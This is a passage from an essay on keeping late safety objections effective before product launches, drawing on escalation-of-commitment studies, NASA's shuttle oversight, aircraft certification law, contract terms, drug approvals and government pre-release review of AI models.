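A company can still use an AI model internally if it doesn't release it, whereas an unreleased heater is worth little more than its parts. In the earlier formula, where a successful launch was worth 150 and a failure cost 200, a company could accept a failure risk of up to 75% if its unreleased product was worth nothing. If the unreleased product is worth 100, the limit falls to 25%. An AI company that can profit from using a model internally therefore has less reason to take risks with a public release, but more reason to take risks with internal use.

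### Government checks before release

AI companies have some legal duties when they release a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California law on advanced AI and with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what reasonably foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An employee with a late objection can therefore argue that one of those conditions has occurred, though the company still makes the decision.

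The American government became more directly involved in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework, explicitly without a licensing requirement, that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

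Officials who can block a release have not paid for the model's training and don't have to meet its launch date. The June order against Anthropic shows that they can act even after customers have begun to rely on a model. Checking the model before release would have been less disruptive. But 30 days is a long time to wait when a model may be the company's newest for only eleven weeks, so companies will be tempted to submit unfinished models. The government would then test a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

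The process is also hard to judge from outside. Axios reported that when officials briefed companies in August, many questions remained open, including how long a review would take and who would carry it out. The framework did not define how much national security risk would be too much. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported. A drug company can read the FDA's standards before it starts a trial, but an engineer at an AI company who finds a fault shortly before a launch may not know whether the government would consider it important.

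## What keeps a late objection effective?

Before it has any finished stock, a company can decide what evidence would stop a launch. Suppose the heater company wrote a rule in June, when production began, that if even one safety switch stuck in the final test of sixty heaters, it would hold the stock until it knew why. The managers could already forecast in June that a six-week delay would cost $400,000 and a recall $20 million.

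In September, two switches stick. The production director notices that both came from the same tray of parts and that the test is harsher than normal use. He estimates a 1% chance of a recall, which works out to an average loss of $200,000, and proposes shipping the heaters. Under the June rule, the company would hold them.

The director may be right, in which case shipping saves $200,000 on average. But if the chance of a recall is really 10%, shipping costs $2 million on average, which is $1.6 million worse than waiting. Trusting explanations like his saves money only if they are right more than about eight times in nine. People who want to launch can nearly always think of an explanation, so following the rule will probably work better. The rule could also include grounds for overriding it, such as a clean test of another sixty heaters, which would be unlikely if one switch in thirty were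 bad.

Writing a stopping rule early protects against wishful estimates of the risk, but the rule has to use the costs the company will face at the go/no-go point. In the earlier example, the acceptable risk rose from 25% before production to 45% afterwards. A manager who wrote the 25% limit into the rule would scrap finished products with risks between 25% and 45%, even though they were worth launching.

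### Do people obey stopping rules?

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several remedies for escalation. Business students chose which of a brewery's two beers should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice had done badly, and then divided a further sum between the two. Students gave less to the failing beer if they had set minimum targets beforehand, were told that a bad result would not count against them, or expected to be judged on how they made the decision. Students who expected to be judged on the outcome tended to give more.

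FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records one attempt to replicate this, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, which failed. The attempt tested how people respond to being judged on their methods or their results, so it doesn't show whether minimum targets work.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found in experiments that senior executives strongly tended to stick with a failing new product. Neither better information nor asking the executives to commit at launch to their own stopping rule helped much. A rule that someone else had set in advance worked better, as did bringing in a new person to decide. Executives who write their own rule may make it lenient, or feel free to reinterpret it.

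Even a rule from above can backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Some of them read that its new product had to win at least 25% of the market. In the case, the product had 23.75% after two years. Of the students given this minimum, 73% chose to continue with the product, compared with 51% of the others. The students given the minimum seem to have seen the narrow miss as a near success.

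In a second experiment, the case stated that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10%, and the share was 9.5%. Even so, 60% of students continued, compared with 43% without the rule, though the difference was only marginally significant. Students faced no penalty for breaking the rule. For such a rule to hold, a company would have to have someone outside the project apply it, and make exceptions at least as hard to get as a delay. AI companies' safety thresholds have the same weakness when the executives who want a release can also revise the thresholds.

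In earlier studies of remedies for escalation of commitment, stopping was always the right answer, according to *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a summary by the German research foundation DFG of a project led by Schulz-Hardt. A remedy that simply made people timid would therefore have looked effective, although in practice it would also lead them to stop good projects.

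### Bringing in someone new

A manager who didn't approve a project has no past decision to defend and risks less of their reputation by stopping it. In Liang's first experiment, with no stopping rule, 35% of the students who had inherited the product continued with it, compared with 67% of those who had launched it themselves. Dunegan, a management researcher, tested the idea in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. But FORRT lists the 2022 replication, which tested the same idea, as mixed.

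Successors can take on the loyalties of the people they replace. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, told 55 undergraduates that another student had put $5 million into a company division that then did badly. Those who first imagined that student's thoughts and feelings gave the division more of the next $10 million than those who tried to stay objective. In another experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time they had worked either with other people or alone. Those who wrote about working with others then invested more in a stranger's failing choice. These samples are small, and two of the three experiments only just reached statistical significance. Still, a successor from the same department who has known the project's leader for years has a much stronger connection than any of these students had.

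A new decision-maker can also inherit optimism about a product. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, asked managers to decide on a product launch and then to reconsider it after bad news. People could escalate their commitment without having been involved in the first decision, because they had formed a good opinion of the product early on and didn't adjust it enough. If so, a new decision-maker who starts by reading the sales forecast may end up as committed as the old one, and it might help to show them the fault report first.

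In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017), two members of that team later questioned whether a company needs to change the decision-maker at all when it runs a project in stages that it can abandon. If Conlon and Garland are right about the completion effect, it also influences new decision-makers.

An outsider reviewing a late objection knows less about the product than the project's own staff, and at a go/no-go meeting a few days before launch may have to rely on those staff to explain the objection. An organisation can avoid this by appointing the outsider early and letting them follow the work without making them responsible for its schedule.

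### Engineers who answer to somebody else

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

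The power to grant waivers and classify anomalies mattered because, with both the space shuttle's foam and its O-rings, the people who had to meet the launch dates also decided whether the latest damage was normal.

NASA's first big test of stronger technical oversight came in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the Columbia accident. Foam could still break away from some parts of the fuel tank. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, registered a "no-go" at the flight readiness review. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that a long delay would only create more schedule pressure later, because the shuttle had to finish building the space station before it retired in 2010.

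Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could wait on the station for a rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July. Their objection did not stop the launch, but unlike Thiokol's in 1986, it reached Griffin, the head of the agency, in full and with their names on it, and he had to give his reasons.

NASA eventually gave the role to engineering, safety and medical staff, most of them at its field centres rather than in a separate body paid by headquarters. This puts the authority close to the work. But a centre needs programmes to keep its staff employed, so its managers are less detached from a project than the Board wanted.

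Anyone on a NASA project can also use a formal dissent procedure. A person who disagrees with a decision can agree after all, disagree but support the decision, or register a dissent. If they dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can go up another level, and eventually to the head of NASA. The joint document addresses a failure seen in 1986, when Marshall's managers passed on their own version of Thiokol's argument.

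The procedure depends on somebody being willing to start it. It also takes time, and a project manager who has told the next level up may proceed at risk while the appeal continues. Proceeding is sensible for an engineering drawing that can be corrected later, but a launch would make the appeal pointless.

The Starliner case suggests that formal channels aren't enough. NASA had technical authorities and a dissent procedure when it accepted the thruster risk, but investigators still heard that people were discouraged from objecting. A member of the agency's safety panel said in a meeting reported by Spaceflight Now that, by June 2026, NASA had rewritten the commercial crew programme's rules to clarify who is responsible for what during a mission, and Boeing's mission managers were working directly with NASA's. It won't be clear how well these changes work until people on the programme have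 to object again.

### Changing the law on aircraft certification

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tried to protect objections raised inside private companies. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, gave employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers protection from retaliation similar to what airline staff already had. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which would have covered the test pilot's slow response to MCAS.

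The act also requires the FAA to individually approve the engineers who check Boeing's designs on its behalf, and to assign its own advisers to stay in touch with them. The agency can't delegate approval of a safety-critical feature until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react, such as the four seconds Boeing allowed for pilots to respond.

The FAA was slow to carry this out. The Senate Commerce Committee found that by December 2021 the agency had missed the deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, had not done that year's survey of its safety culture, and had not proposed a rule requiring manufacturers to adopt safety management systems. The FAA issued the final rule in April 2024. The committee also heard from Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer who had been told to prepare engines for tests and then conduct the same tests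 on the FAA's behalf.

An expert panel set up under the act reported on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised engineers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. Many employees did not trust the company's reporting system to keep them anonymous. The panel had nearly finished its work when the door panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, so the accident didn't prompt these findings.

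The act included a stopping rule, which Congress lifted while two Boeing models were awaiting certification. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner unless it had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 did not have one, but Boeing had expected them to be certified before the deadline. As the date approached, Boeing's chief executive said the company might have to cancel the MAX 10. Congress removed the deadline for both models that December.

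The safety argument for this was that different alerts could confuse pilots who move between versions of the MAX. In return, Congress also required extra protection against false sensor readings, which Boeing would have to add to older MAX aircraft as well. But the argument about confusion was just as good in 2020. Since then, Boeing had built aircraft and sold hundreds more, which had made refusing them expensive.

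### Contracts that allow for a delay

A company can also prevent some of the pressure by making fewer promises that a delay would break. The simplest way is to decide on production and launch separately, as the US government did with COVID-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. The company can state in the production order that it does not commit anyone to a launch, and name the person who will decide on the launch. This separation may still fail if officials announce the launch when they place the order, as they did with the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

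Contracts can excuse a delay for safety reasons. If the contract in the earlier example waived the late-delivery penalty whenever the company held the product to investigate a safety fault, the lowest risk that justifies waiting would fall from 10% back to 1%.

Ordinary contracts seldom go that far. The US government's standard clause on excusable delays covers fires, floods, strikes and epidemics, but only if the cause was beyond the contractor's control and not its fault. A sticking switch in the company's own heater would not qualify. The customer has reason to insist on this, because a supplier that was going to be late anyway could claim to have found a safety problem. To guard against this, the two sides could agree on a laboratory to confirm the fault, or waive the penalty only for the first few weeks.

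A contract can also tie the delivery date to approval. If the heater company promises delivery "thirty days after certification", a late certificate no longer puts it in breach. The shops then can't be sure when the heaters will arrive, so they will probably want a lower price.

Payment for unused stock reduces the company's fear of having to write everything off. If a customer or government promises to pay 60 for stock scrapped for safety reasons, the effect is the same as a resale value of 60, which lowered the company's limit from 75% to 45% in the earlier example. The payment should be less than the stock cost to make, or the company will have little reason to make it carefully. At 60, the company still loses 40 of the 100 it spent.

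A company can announce a range instead of a single launch date. If its engineers see an even chance of being ready by 1 October and a 90% chance by 15 November, it can say "this autumn" and announce the exact date once the final tests are over. Advertising costs more to arrange at short notice. Customers may also hear only the earlier date, and staff may slow down if they know they have until November.

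A working fallback reduces the harm from waiting. Because NASA had SpaceX's Dragon, it could bring Starliner home empty in 2024 and has been able to hold it back since. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order from Boeing from six flights to four, and in a May 2026 filing it added six to SpaceX's contract, Spaceflight Now reports. But NASA has come to depend on this fallback. If a fault grounded Dragon now, NASA would have no other American spacecraft to take crews to the station, so an objection to flying Dragon would be much harder to accept.

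### A review that came after the contract

Under the U.S. National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency has to study the likely effects of a major action before it commits to it. A federal appeals court applied this rule in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a case about whale hunting.

An 1855 treaty gives the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, a right to hunt whales, and the tribe wanted to resume hunting grey whales after the species came off the endangered list. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to seek a quota for the tribe from the International Whaling Commission. NOAA produced a draft environmental assessment in August 1997, after opponents complained that it hadn't done one. On 13 October it signed a new agreement with the tribe, and four days later it published the final assessment, which found no significant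 effect on the environment.

The judges ruled two to one that the assessment had come too late. NOAA had already made a written commitment and worked to fulfil it, and the majority thought this had very likely slanted the assessment in the tribe's favour. They did not have to decide whether the assessment was wrong. They ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and redo the assessment under conditions that would allow an objective study.

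In this case, the court treated a signed contract as a reason to distrust a later review, without requiring proof that any official was biased. A conditional contract might have survived. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the same court had required a full environmental study before the government sold most of the oil and gas leases at issue, but not before it sold those that still let it forbid all disturbance of the surface.

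The new assessment, in 2001, reached the same conclusion as the old one. The first may have been sound, or officials who had supported the hunt for five years may have been unwilling to change their minds just because a court told them to start again. Opponents sued again, and in 2002 the court required a much fuller study. NOAA did not clear the way for hunting until June 2024, so the tribe waited 24 years after *Metcalf* to use a right that the government had always recognised.

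The act applies to federal agencies, not to companies deciding whether to ship heaters. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies, although that case did not concern when the studies are done. A company could still borrow the idea by requiring its safety staff to finish a first assessment before the sales department signs any agreement that sets a date.

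### Checking hurried approvals again

Some hurried decisions are unavoidable. Cohen, Gurun and Li, who found the December surge in drug approvals, suggest two remedies in a brief for the Cato Institute. A regulator could spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or it could put some of the drugs it approves in busy periods into a "holding tank", where reviewers would review them again before final approval.

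Setting monthly targets to spread approvals out could replace one large deadline with twelve small ones. The same researchers found a rush of approvals at the end of each month. They also found that regulators approve especially many drugs in December if they have approved few earlier in the year. Any count that officials expect to be judged by may cause a similar rush.

The holding tank would delay only a few drugs. The FDA's main drug centre approved seven novel drugs in December 2025, so a month-long second look would have added at most seven months of delay across all of them. The holding tank could exempt urgent drugs, whose patients have the most to lose from waiting. Cohen and colleagues put the loss from rushed reviews at $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year, using a low value of $885,000 per life. Their count of deaths is very uncertain, but even a small fraction of the lower figure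 would pay for many reviewers.

Nobody seems to have tried having a second team review a drug after a first team has provisionally approved it. The second team would know that its colleagues had approved the drug, and the company might announce the provisional approval and start shipping to warehouses. The second team could then feel that it had to prove the drug unsafe. It would do better to form its own view of the label and the main risks before seeing the first team's conclusions.

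### The cost of saying no too easily

Giving every qualified objector a veto would keep late objections from being ignored, but it is worthwhile only if delays cost little enough compared with failures. In the invented group of 1,000 launches described earlier, 300 drew an objection and six of those failed. Vetoes would therefore cause 300 delays to prevent six failures, or 50 delays per failure. If a delay costs 2 and a failure 200, the vetoes are worthwhile, since 50 delays cost 100. If a delay costs 20, the 50 delays cost 1,000, five times as much as the failure they prevent. People would probably also object more often if they knew that every objection would stop a launch.

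A delay may lead to deaths. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, withdrew it in the United States after it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in about one in 10,000 infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, so the withdrawal was easy to defend there. Worldwide, the virus killed roughly half a million young children a year, or about one in every 260 born. Among 10,000 infants in the average country, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved about 19 lives and caused one blockage, which doctors can often treat. But health officials in poorer countries were reluctant to give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and its successors did not start to arrive until the mid-2000s.

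Some objectors have motives other than safety. When a generic drug is about to reach the market, the maker of the original can petition the FDA to refuse it, often on the grounds that the generic may not be safe or equivalent. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, in *Citizen Petitions* (2016), found that the FDA denied 92% of these petitions between 2011 and 2015. In 2007, Congress had told the agency not to delay an approval because of a petition unless public health required it. That rule is a reasonable defence against tactical objections, but officials who deny so many petitions may find it hard to read the next one with an open mind.

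A veto can also make everyone else less careful. If two reviewers each catch 80% of faults and work independently, only 4% get past both. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only half, 25% get through, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan has similarly argued that extra guards at nuclear sites may reduce security if each guard counts on the others. Reviewers are less likely to rely on each other if they run different tests and sign off on different things.

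An objector can have powers short of a veto. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't solve it before the car reaches the end of the work station. Many pulls cause almost no disruption, so workers can pull the cord even when they might be wrong. An objector to a product launch could likewise have the power to force a pause of a few days, or to take the question to somebody outside the project. If the pause costs 0.2 instead of 20, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a loss of 200 is enough to justify it. A few days would give the objector time to prepare better charts than Thiokol's engineers managed in an afternoon, though not to fix a booster joint or redesign an engine inlet.
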